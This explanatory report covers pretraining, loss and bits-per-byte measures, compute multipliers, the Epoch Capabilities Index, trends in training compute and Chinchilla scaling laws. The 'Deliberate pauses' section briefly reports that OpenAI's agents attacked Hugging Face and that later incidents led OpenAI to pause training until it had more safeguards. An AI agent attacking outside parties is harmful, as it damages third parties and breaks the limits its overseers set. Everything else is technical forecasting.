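# Pretraining gains under slower compute growth, and how improvements across AI development combine

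## What pretraining is and how its gains are measured

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage in building a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude. In this stage, a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large amount of writing and computer code. Later stages train the model to follow instructions, work through problems and operate software. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research institute that tracks the field, estimates that the computing power, or compute, used to train the leading language models has grown 5× a year since 2020. It is unclear whether models would keep improving if that growth slowed, and the answer depends partly on how one measures improvement.

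### From pretraining to use

Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 is a useful example because the company documented how it built the model. Microsoft AI (2026) pretrained it on 30 trillion tokens of public and licensed text, including web pages and code from GitHub. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, such as a common word, part of a rarer word, or a punctuation mark. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens beforehand. During pretraining, the network reads a stretch of text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the right token slightly more probable next time.

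Microsoft then ran two shorter rounds of the same training, known as mid-training. According to Lockwood's notes on the technical report, the first used 3.4 trillion tokens, weighted towards science, mathematics and code, and the second used 150 billion tokens with still longer stretches of text. The result was a base model, meaning a model that has been pretrained but not yet trained any further. A base model does little besides continue text, so if it is given a question, it may well produce more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web.

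Post-training is the training that follows pretraining. Microsoft fine-tuned separate copies of the base model into specialised ones, according to *Microsoft strikes out on its own*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Fine-tuning means further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Microsoft also used reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model towards those that scored well. Microsoft's report calls its long RL runs "climbs". Microsoft tracked one climb by the share of problems the model solved in a single attempt on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Outside developers got access only after post-training, at first in a private preview.

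The stages overlap. Mid-training already uses material similar to that used in post-training, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in November 2026 that new methods can blur the line between phases. He still distinguishes pretraining, which creates a model's latent abilities, from the later work of drawing them out.

### Where the computing power goes

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications. A common rule of thumb, which the AI company Magic uses in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, is that training takes six FLOP per parameter per token. MAI-Thinking-1 has about a trillion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts", a design that sends each token through only part of the network, here 35 billion parameters. Multiplying six by 35 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens gives roughly 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP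 for its pretraining, which Microsoft ran on 8,192 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) reports that the company used 16,000 of those chips for 38 days to train the successor, MAI-Base-2, with post-training still to come.

In RL, unlike in pretraining, the model has to generate many attempts at each task before it can learn from them, so a large part of the compute goes to generating text. The size of that part is mostly unknown outside the laboratories. According to an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, there is too little public data on post-training compute to work out a trend.

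Inference compute is what a finished model uses when it answers. Producing one token takes about two FLOP per active parameter, or 70 billion FLOP for MAI-Thinking-1. A long answer of 10,000 tokens, most of them intermediate reasoning, uses about 7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. Nine billion such answers would use as much compute as the pretraining run. A widely used product could plausibly produce that many, and if the model reasons for longer on each question, its inference compute matches its pretraining compute after fewer answers.

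Researchers use experiment compute for runs, most of them small, to decide what goes into the final run. These experiments are hard to skip. The same Epoch AI essay quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many changes look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale.

### Pretraining loss

Researchers test a base model on text kept out of its training data and record the probability it gave to each actual next token. The loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability.

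| Probability given to the correct token | Loss on that token |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | 0.92 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 |

The pretraining loss is the average, over all tokens in the test text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave each token. Lower is better. If the text had just two tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, the loss would be about 0.80. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here about 2.2, which means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens. OpenAI uses the term log-perplexity for its own figures, which is another name for the loss.

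No model can bring the loss to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. Nobody could be sure of the next word after "My sister's name is". This unpredictability sets a floor, and the loss above it is called the reducible loss. The significance of an improvement depends on how much reducible loss was left. A fall from 0.80 to 0.75 removes a sixth of the reducible loss if the floor is 0.50, but half of it if the floor is 0.70. OpenAI does not know where the floor lies for its own test text. Pachocki expects apparent progress to slow as models approach the floor, with each small gain then representing a larger leap in ability. A flattening loss curve alone is therefore weak evidence that pretraining has stopped making models more capable.

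Losses on different texts cannot be compared. Code is full of repeated names and fixed syntax, so a model usually predicts it better than it predicts a novel. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* therefore reports separate base-model results for code, question answering, science and mathematics. OpenAI's headline figures come from its internal codebase, which outsiders cannot use for testing.

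A subtler problem is that average loss per token isn't comparable between models with different tokenizers. Suppose two models read the same 100-byte passage (a byte is roughly one letter of English). Model A's tokenizer splits it into 25 tokens, with an average loss of 2.0 and a total loss of 50. Model B's splits it into 20 longer tokens, with an average loss of 2.4 and a total loss of 48. Model B predicted the passage slightly better, but its average loss is higher because it had fewer, harder predictions to make. For this reason, *zip2zip* (2025), a paper on adaptive tokenizers, rules out token-level perplexity for such comparisons.

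The usual fix is to measure loss in bits per byte. *Byte Language Models* (2026) calculates this by multiplying the loss by the number of tokens, then dividing by the number of bytes and by the natural logarithm of 2. Model A then scores 0.72 and model B 0.69, which puts them in the right order. Small differences between laboratories still deserve caution, because *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) lists as its first myth the belief, held by many researchers, that bits per byte is fully neutral between tokenizers.

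Companies can compare their models cleanly when they use the same tokenizer and test text, and this has happened at least once. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft measured its new base model on OpenAI's test set and got 0.819. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reproduces a statement by Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI work, calling the numbers directly comparable because the two companies share a tokenizer. Suleyman added that access to OpenAI's test set was a special case.

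Loss also doesn't reflect capability gains made after pretraining. OpenAI points out that chain-of-thought reasoning, where a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, drastically raises capability without changing the loss.

### Algorithmic progress, compute multipliers and effective compute

Researchers can improve a model by using more FLOP in training or by getting more performance from each FLOP. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. The term is slightly misleading because it covers better training data as well as better algorithms, and the Epoch AI essay uses "software progress" for that reason.

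The compute multiplier expresses one such improvement as a factor. If a standard method needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain loss and a new method needs half that, the new method has a compute multiplier of 2. Effective compute is training compute times the product of all the multipliers gained since some reference year. With the old method as the reference, a laboratory that uses 10²⁵ FLOP with the new method has 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute, since the old method would have needed that much to do as well. A cleaner dataset with a multiplier of 1.5 would raise the figure to 3 × 10²⁵, provided that the two gains multiply.

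Laboratories measure multipliers with families of small models. jianyuh (2026) describes Microsoft's procedure in reading notes on the MAI-Thinking-1 report. The team trains a "ladder" of models of increasing size with the existing recipe and fits a curve of loss against compute. It then trains a second ladder with one change to the recipe. For each model in the second ladder, the team uses the baseline curve to estimate how much compute the old recipe would have needed to reach the same loss. Microsoft divides that figure by the compute actually spent and calls the ratio the Efficiency Gain. The team trains models of several sizes because a multiplier can grow or shrink with scale.

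The measure is much less precise for comparisons between companies. Microsoft says that MAI-Base-2 is 4 to 12 times more efficient to pretrain than DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a Chinese open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), according to TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft MAI Base 2*. Magic claims a factor of 127 over DeepSeek V4 Pro, based on its own loss measurements on its own held-out data. These multipliers combine the effects of architecture, data and tuning, and they also depend on how closely the test text resembles each model's training data.

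Distillation also complicates the idea of effective compute. A small model learns from the outputs of a larger one and can reach much of the larger model's ability with a fraction of the compute, so the multiplier looks enormous. But as the Epoch AI essay notes, distillation does not let a laboratory that has trained only up to 10²⁵ FLOP go beyond what its best model at that budget can do. Matching a level of capability that some model has already reached is catch-up progress, and fast catch-up progress does not necessarily mean that the best models are improving equally fast.

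### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Loss does not capture the effects of post-training, so researchers compare finished models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, the best models usually take one to three years to score near the maximum on a benchmark, which is too short a period to show a long trend. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single score per model, using the method described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025).

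The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who took different tests. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))). A model scores 50% where its capability equals the difficulty, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a steep slope, so a model with a capability of 140 should score 25% and one with a capability of 150 should score 72%. The WeirdML benchmark has the same difficulty but a shallower slope, so those models should score 39% and 59%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores at once.

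Epoch AI set the size of an ECI point by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Other anchors would have given other numbers, so a point has no physical meaning, unlike a FLOP. According to Epoch AI's guide to the index, only comparisons between models are meaningful, not absolute values, and a ten-point gain counts the same anywhere on the scale under the index's statistical assumptions. That equality is a result of the formula chosen. The index also inherits the faults of its benchmarks, including the temptation for developers to train towards them, and scores can shift slightly when new results are added.

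Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, keeps its own version of the index, the AECI. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report released with the model, Anthropic describes fitting the index to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its scores are not directly comparable with public ECI scores, and Anthropic names the choice of benchmarks as its greatest source of uncertainty. In July 2026 Anthropic put Claude Opus 5 at 162.1, with a wide 95% interval from 158.0 to 167.3, and could not distinguish it statistically from Claude Mythos 5 at 161.3.

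### Two separate questions

For pretraining to keep adding capability when training compute grows more slowly, base models must keep getting better at prediction through improved methods and data, and better prediction must still make models more capable after post-training. A rising ECI alone cannot show that this is happening, because ECI would also rise if pretraining had stalled and all the gains came from RL.

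Gains in different parts of development multiply if they act independently, so an architecture with a multiplier of 2 and a dataset with a multiplier of 2 would give 4 together. If both fix the same weakness, they may give only 2.5. Gains from different stages have no agreed common unit, because RL and longer reasoning do not show up in pretraining loss. Any one technique may stop producing gains, so a steady trend, like the one Moore's law describes for computer chips, needs new techniques to arrive as old ones fade.

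Forecasts depend heavily on both answers. A trend that rests on compute alone ends when money, chips or electrical power run short, and Epoch AI's dashboard shows training costs rising 3.5× a year, or more than 500-fold in five years. Suppose training compute now grows 5× a year and slows to 2×. With no algorithmic progress, the yearly gain, measured in orders of magnitude, falls to 43% of what it was. If better methods and data contribute another 3× a year throughout, growth in effective compute slows from 15× a year to 6×, and the yearly gain falls only to about two thirds of what it was. The second figure assumes that these improvements multiply with compute and continue at the same rate when compute grows more slowly.

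## How fast training compute is growing and what could slow it

The rate of 5× a year comes from an exponential trend that Epoch AI fits to its estimates of training compute for language models that ranked among the five largest at release. The 90% interval for the yearly rate is 4× to 6×. In the version of 5 November 2026, the trend has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. Outsiders now find the rate hard to check. Josh You warns in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that data on closed models is thin after early 2025.

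The largest known training run is for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If Grok 4 was exactly on the trend, the largest run in November 2026 would be about eight times as large, or 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Nobody outside the laboratories knows whether such a run has happened, so growth in training compute may already have slowed without outsiders noticing.

### How training can outgrow the supply of chips

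The supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than 5× a year. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5× a year since 2024, down from about 6× in 2023, when ChatGPT set off a rush for Nvidia's H100 chip. These figures are rough because chip designers rarely disclose exact sales, and Epoch AI has to estimate most of them (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025, *AI Chip Sales Documentation*).

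The 2.5× figure is the annual growth in sales of new chips. The stock of installed chips can grow at a different rate for a while, and it roughly tripled in 2025. If sales keep growing 2.5× a year, the stock will eventually grow at about that rate too.

While the world's AI compute grows 2.5× a year, training compute can grow 5× a year only if runs get longer, the leading laboratories take a larger share of the world's chips, or they put more of their own chips on a single run. Suppose a laboratory has 12% of the world's AI compute, uses half of it for research and training, and puts a third of that half into its largest run. That run uses 2% of the world's compute. If run length stops growing, the run's share has to double every year to sustain 5× growth, and it would reach 64% after five years. The laboratory would run short of chips well before then, because it also needs them for customers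 and experiments.

### Chips, speed, utilisation and time

The compute of a training run is the number of chips multiplied by the peak speed of each chip, the share of that speed used (the utilisation), and the length of the run. For example, 100,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of peak for 90 days, perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each factor, using large models since 2018. The last column below is calculated from the logarithms of the growth rates because the factors multiply.

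| Factor | Growth per year | Share of the growth in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | about 40% |
| Length of run | 1.53× | about a third |
| Speed per chip | 1.41× | about a quarter |

The three rates multiply to 3.6×, less than the 4.2× that Epoch AI found by fitting training compute directly, because the data has different gaps for each factor. Epoch AI left utilisation out of the breakdown. It had utilisation figures for only 22 models, which suggested growth of about 1.1× a year. Utilisation can't contribute much for long, because a laboratory that already gets 40% of peak speed could gain at most 2.5× in total.

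### Why run length has a limit

Longer training runs add compute without requiring extra chips. In a separate analysis of 38 large language models released since 2020, Epoch AI found that training time grew about 1.4× a year. But a laboratory that starts a long run commits to the methods and hardware it has at the start, while one that waits can start with better ones.

If training must end on a fixed date, a simple model gives the best length for a training run. Raw compute is proportional to the run's length in years, *T*. If efficiency improves at a continuous rate *g*, a run that starts *T* years before the deadline uses methods and chips that are e^(−gT) times as efficient as those available at the deadline. Effective compute is therefore proportional to *T*·e^(−gT), which is largest when *T* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI estimates that algorithmic progress is 3× a year and that hardware performance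 per dollar grows 1.35× a year, so *g* is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40. The best length is then 0.715 years, or 8.6 months.

That matches Epoch AI's median, which has a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. On the existing trend, frontier runs would reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The gains shrink well before the limit. In this model, extending a run from six months to 8.6 months adds 43% to the raw FLOP but only about 6% to the useful result. Faster algorithmic progress would also make the best run shorter, so a laboratory whose methods were improving quickly could rationally use less training compute. The model assumes that a laboratory can't adopt improvements partway through a run, but Epoch AI thinks developers can add new chips during one.

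If run length stops growing and nothing else changes, 5× a year becomes about 3.6×.

### How much compute the laboratories have

Epoch AI measures fleets in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for the end of 2025:

| Laboratory | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval |
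|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

According to Epoch AI, these five together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute, and OpenAI had 10% to 15%. Much of the rest went to other uses, such as choosing posts and advertisements on social media. The leading laboratories could therefore still increase their compute faster than the industry as a whole.

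In You's example, Anthropic and OpenAI start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry produces chips.

OpenAI's plans imply some slowing in the growth of its computing power. The power capacity of its data centres roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. The company internally forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, capacity would grow 2.5× a year, by You's calculation. Newer chips do more work per watt, which multiplied OpenAI's growth in computing power by about 1.4 in 2025. With the same gain each year, its computing power would grow about 3.5× a year to the end of 2027.

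### Money

AI laboratories have so far been able to fund rapid growth in compute. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts growth in compute spending at 4× a year for Anthropic and 3× for OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, estimate that the two companies' combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August.

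AI developers can also borrow against future revenue. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes nearly $50 billion of debt behind an expansion that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips, which a special-purpose company buys and leases to Anthropic. Another $15.2 billion pays for data centres at five sites. Campbell Hutcheson, who wrote the analysis, concludes that financing is unlikely to be the near-term limit on compute.

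Broadcom and Google carry some of the risk, though. Broadcom, which supplies the TPU systems, backs $30 billion of the chip debt, and Google conditionally backs the data centre leases. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the largest part that Broadcom backs and wanted 8.5% on the part it doesn't. Part of that difference comes from the order in which lenders are repaid. The deals show that investors will lend to a laboratory at this scale when a richer supplier shares the losses, but not that they would lend to the laboratory alone.

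Richer companies also face financial limits. Capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Total AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. You estimates that once the top laboratories can no longer increase their share, compute growth of 4× a year would require this spending to more than double annually. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass $8 trillion in 2030, which he thinks is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

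### Power and building sites

A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front, so the ten extra gigawatts in You's reading of OpenAI's forecast would cost around $380 billion. Companies are deciding much of the capacity for 2028 now, because gigawatt sites take about two years to build.

Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest single AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3× a year. Planned sites suggest slower growth of roughly 2.2× a year: SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and Meta expects its Hyperion site to have 3.7 million by January 2028. Training compute could still grow faster than this if a company announces a larger site or splits one training run across several.

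### Memory chips

AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Manufacturers join the two in a step called advanced packaging. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Venkat Somala writes that this memory and packaging, rather than the processors, were the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025. Memory now makes up 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024.

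Chip-factory capacity could become a limit later. *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (May 2025), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, put AI's share of that capacity at around 15%. That share can double fewer than three times before AI chips fill the factories and further growth depends on building new ones. Supply can still jump in the short run. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of the TPUs that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

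### Competition inside the laboratory

A lab with plenty of chips may not use them for a larger training run. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and serving customers. In 2024, most of OpenAI's R&D compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025.

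Customer demand is growing quickly and could slow the growth of training compute by competing for the same chips. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry couldn't meet this demand even with capital spending near $700 billion. Serving customers brings in money immediately, while a training run pays off later, if at all. Laboratories may also find that other kinds of training give more for the same compute, and GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. More efficient inference eases some of the pressure on chips. Epoch AI found that the capacity to serve AI agents grew 4.6× in a year while the underlying computing power grew 2.6×.

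### Deliberate pauses

A laboratory may also stop training because it doesn't trust its safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in RL training before deployment, announced on 18 August, and a hold on its largest planned RL run until 28 August. Both followed an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In September, after more incidents, OpenAI paused training of its latest models and told the Associated Press that it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

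The August pause ended, but it is less certain that the September one did. By 17 November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version than the one OpenAI had shelved in September. OpenAI was evidently running its top models again, but it could have done most of the training for this one before the pause. Short pauses make little difference to the trend. If training compute grows 5× a year, a two-week delay leaves it about 6% lower on a given date than it would have been, and a three-month delay leaves it a third lower.

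### Three growth scenarios

People who expect steady growth to about 2028 can cite the hardware and sites that companies have already ordered. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone describe their financing for Anthropic as the first deal in a programme of more than 20 gigawatts through 2028. Epoch AI says the main trends appear set to continue through 2030.

On a more pessimistic reading, orders depend on revenue and can shrink. You sees no guarantee that rapid growth in capital spending will last beyond 2026. Redwood Research expected training compute to grow about 3.5× a year, with spending growing 2.6× and performance per dollar 1.35×. It expected this growth to slow by around 2029 as investment or factory capacity ran short. The disagreement is largely about whether revenue will keep tripling each year. You and Bye note that revenue growth may have slowed during 2026,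 but the figures are too uncertain to be sure.

| Scenario | Growth per year | Growth over three years | What it would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 5× | 125× | With run length at its limit, the largest run's share of world compute doubles every year |
| Middle | 3× | 27× | Chip supply grows 2.5× a year and the largest run's share grows 1.2× |
| Slow | 2× | 8× | The share stays constant and spending on chips grows by about a third a year |

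The middle scenario looks most likely for 2027 and 2028. Three estimates give growth of about 3.5× a year: one that removes the growth in run length, Redwood Research's calculation, and OpenAI's power forecast. The first two rest partly on the same data, and customer demand could lower the figure. The slow scenario becomes more plausible from about 2029, when the leading laboratories may have little share left to gain. If spending stayed flat, growth would eventually fall to about 1.5× a year, the current rate of improvement in chip performance per dollar.

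## What scaling laws predict when compute growth slows

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size, its training data or its training compute. The most widely used one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the final losses:

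L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

| Symbol | Meaning | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|
| L | Pretraining loss | |
| N | Number of parameters | |
| D | Number of training tokens | |
| E | Floor: the loss of a perfect predictor | 1.69 |
| A, α | Size of the loss due to a limited model, and how fast it shrinks as N grows | 406.4 and 0.34 |
| B, β | Size of the loss due to limited training, and how fast it shrinks as D grows | 410.7 and 0.28 |

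The reducible loss is L − E, the sum of the last two terms. A/N^α is the reducible loss that would remain if a model of size N trained on unlimited text. B/D^β is the extra loss from stopping after D tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their results on a model called Chinchilla. It used about the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model, but had a quarter of the parameters and read over four times as much text. Putting both models into the formula gives:

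| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Loss due to limited size | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Loss due to limited training | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Reducible loss | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Total predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla loses a little by being smaller and gains more by reading more.

### The best use of a compute budget

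The formula also gives the lowest loss that a given amount of compute can buy. At six FLOP per parameter per token, training compute is C = 6ND. If C is fixed, a larger model has to read fewer tokens. Replacing D with C/(6N) leaves a formula in which only N can vary:

L = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

The loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to N is zero. Multiplying that condition by N gives:

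αA/N^α = βB/D^β

In words, at the best split, 1% more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1% more data. This means that N^α and D^β have to grow in proportion to each other. Since N times D is proportional to C, the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). Putting these back into the formula makes both terms of the reducible loss shrink at the same rate:

L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

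With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the exponent is about 0.15. Ten times the compute then allows 2.8 times the parameters and 3.5 times the tokens, which cuts the reducible loss by about 30%. Doubling the compute cuts it by 10%. Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute.

Many developers deliberately depart from this split. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of Meta's LLaMA-3 8B, which was trained on about 1,875 tokens per parameter, against 20 for Chinchilla. A small model with a long training run takes more compute to train to a given loss but less to run. The choice of ratio makes little difference to the rate of improvement. At any fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, N and D both grow as the square root of compute, and the two terms shrink as C^−0.17 and C^−0.14.

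### Checks on the constants

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from a published chart and refitted the formula. They found that the original constants fit the data poorly. The original fitting program had stopped too early, which one of the original paper's lead authors confirmed, and the paper had rounded the constants too coarsely. The original constants implied that about 70 tokens per parameter was best, while the new fit gives about 20, the ratio Chinchilla itself used.

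The refit has α = 0.348, β = 0.366 and a floor of 1.82. The exponent on compute becomes 0.18, so ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by 34% instead of 30%. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fits a different body of web text and gets 33%. The rate of improvement is therefore fairly well established for models of this kind. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) points out that when α and β are nearly equal, as they are in the refit, the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with scale.

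The floor is much less certain. Raising it from 1.69 to 1.82, as the refit does, cuts Chinchilla's predicted reducible loss from 0.25 to 0.16. If the refit is right, pretraining had much less loss left to remove.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted an earlier law with no floor, in which total loss fell as C^−0.05, or about 11% for every tenfold increase in compute. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula predicts that a tenfold increase from Chinchilla's compute would cut total loss by only about 4%, because most of the remaining loss is floor. Kaplan and colleagues saw no flattening in their data but noted that it had to come eventually, since loss can't go below zero. They also recommended spending most new compute on larger models, with 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the tokens for each tenfold increase, but Hoffmann and colleagues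 overturned that advice.

### How far the formula can be trusted

The largest known training run, for Grok 4, used roughly 850 times as much compute as Chinchilla. Applying the formula to today's models is therefore a long extrapolation, and there is evidence that the formula becomes less accurate the further it is extrapolated. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted it to the smaller runs in the original data and used it to predict the larger ones, and the errors grew as the gap in compute widened. Hoffmann and colleagues had themselves noticed a slight curve in the relation between compute and the lowest achievable loss, so projections from very small models differed from projections from larger ones.

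Other formulas may be more accurate. *Skaling* (2026) proposes one that, in one test, had about a sixth of the Chinchilla formula's error far outside the fitted range. But in another test, which used a fuller set of the same runs, the two formulas had almost equal errors.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) identify one reason long-range forecasts are unreliable in *Small-Scale Experiments*. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to different samples of 128 small training runs. The fitted curves agreed closely near the data, but their estimates of the floor varied widely. Far from the data, a forecast depends mostly on the estimated floor, and small runs reveal little about it. So the percentages in this theory are better suited to comparing fast and slow compute growth than to predicting a particular future model's loss.

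### Diminishing returns in loss

Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss by the same fraction, so the amount removed shrinks each time. For example, three such increases would lower a reducible loss of 0.30 to 0.21, then 0.15, then 0.10. The third removes only 0.04, compared with 0.09 for the first, although it adds a hundred times as much compute. These diminishing returns also applied during the years of rapid progress, when laboratories kept the percentage fall in reducible loss steady by increasing compute exponentially.

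Diminishing returns in loss do not necessarily mean diminishing returns in capability, because a small difference in loss can accompany a clear difference in ability. Chinchilla and Gopher were trained on nearly the same mix of text, and Chinchilla's predicted total loss is only about 3% lower. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%. Chinchilla also did worse than Gopher on only four of 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another collection of tests.

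One reason small gains might matter more as models improve is their effect on long tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) considers a task that fails if the model gets any step wrong. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, then all t steps succeed with probability p^t. The longest task that the model completes with probability s therefore has about ln(s)/ln(p) steps.

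| Accuracy per step | Steps completed with 50% success |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes the longest feasible task ten times as long, though the gain would look negligible on a benchmark of short questions.

Real models don't fully meet these assumptions. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as new words came in. This required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right, and larger ones kept the total correct for more steps. But accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. This happened in larger models too, but not in models that reasoned before answering. Models can also notice and correct mistakes, which the formula doesn't account for.

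A model's loss also doesn't directly determine its accuracy per step. If errors per step fell in proportion to reducible loss, ten times the compute would make feasible tasks about 1.4 times as long, and effective compute growing 15× a year would make them about 1.5 times as long each year. By 2025, the research organisation METR had found that the length of software tasks AI models could complete was doubling every seven months, or growing 3.3× a year. Either errors per step fall much faster than reducible loss, or much of the growth came from later training stages such as RL.

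In general, abilities change irregularly as loss falls. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks improved predictably with scale. Some abilities appear suddenly, and a few get worse before they get better. However, the same paper reports that models trained on the same data mix have similar abilities when their losses are equal, even if their sizes and architectures differ. An architecture that reaches a given loss with half the compute therefore also needs only half the compute to reach the corresponding abilities.

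Changing the data breaks the relation between loss and ability. If a laboratory replaces ordinary web pages with textbooks, its model can become more useful without reaching a lower loss on the old test text, or reach a lower loss without gaining the expected abilities. Loss alone therefore can't measure the part of algorithmic progress that comes from better data. Even with fixed data, researchers have to discover which abilities appear at which loss. OpenAI says it was not clear beforehand that its models would gain their recent skills in mathematics and cybersecurity at the losses where they did.

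### How compute and better methods combine

If better methods raise effective compute from C to mC, reducible loss is proportional to (mC)^−0.15. When m is the product of several independent multipliers, their logarithms add:

log(effective compute) = log(C) + log(m₁) + log(m₂) + …

A slowdown in one factor therefore reduces progress without stopping it. If compute growth drops from 5× to 2× a year while algorithms keep improving 3× a year, reducible loss falls by about 24% a year instead of about 34%. The table below adds the middle scenario for compute growth, 3× a year, and two cases in which algorithmic progress also slows.

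| Compute | Algorithms | Effective compute | Yearly fall in reducible loss | Same, with the refit | Logarithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 3× | 15× | 34% | 38% | 100% |
| 3× | 3× | 9× | 29% | 32% | 81% |
| 2× | 3× | 6× | 24% | 27% | 66% |
| 2× | 2× | 4× | 19% | 22% | 51% |
| 2× | 1× | 2× | 10% | 12% | 26% |

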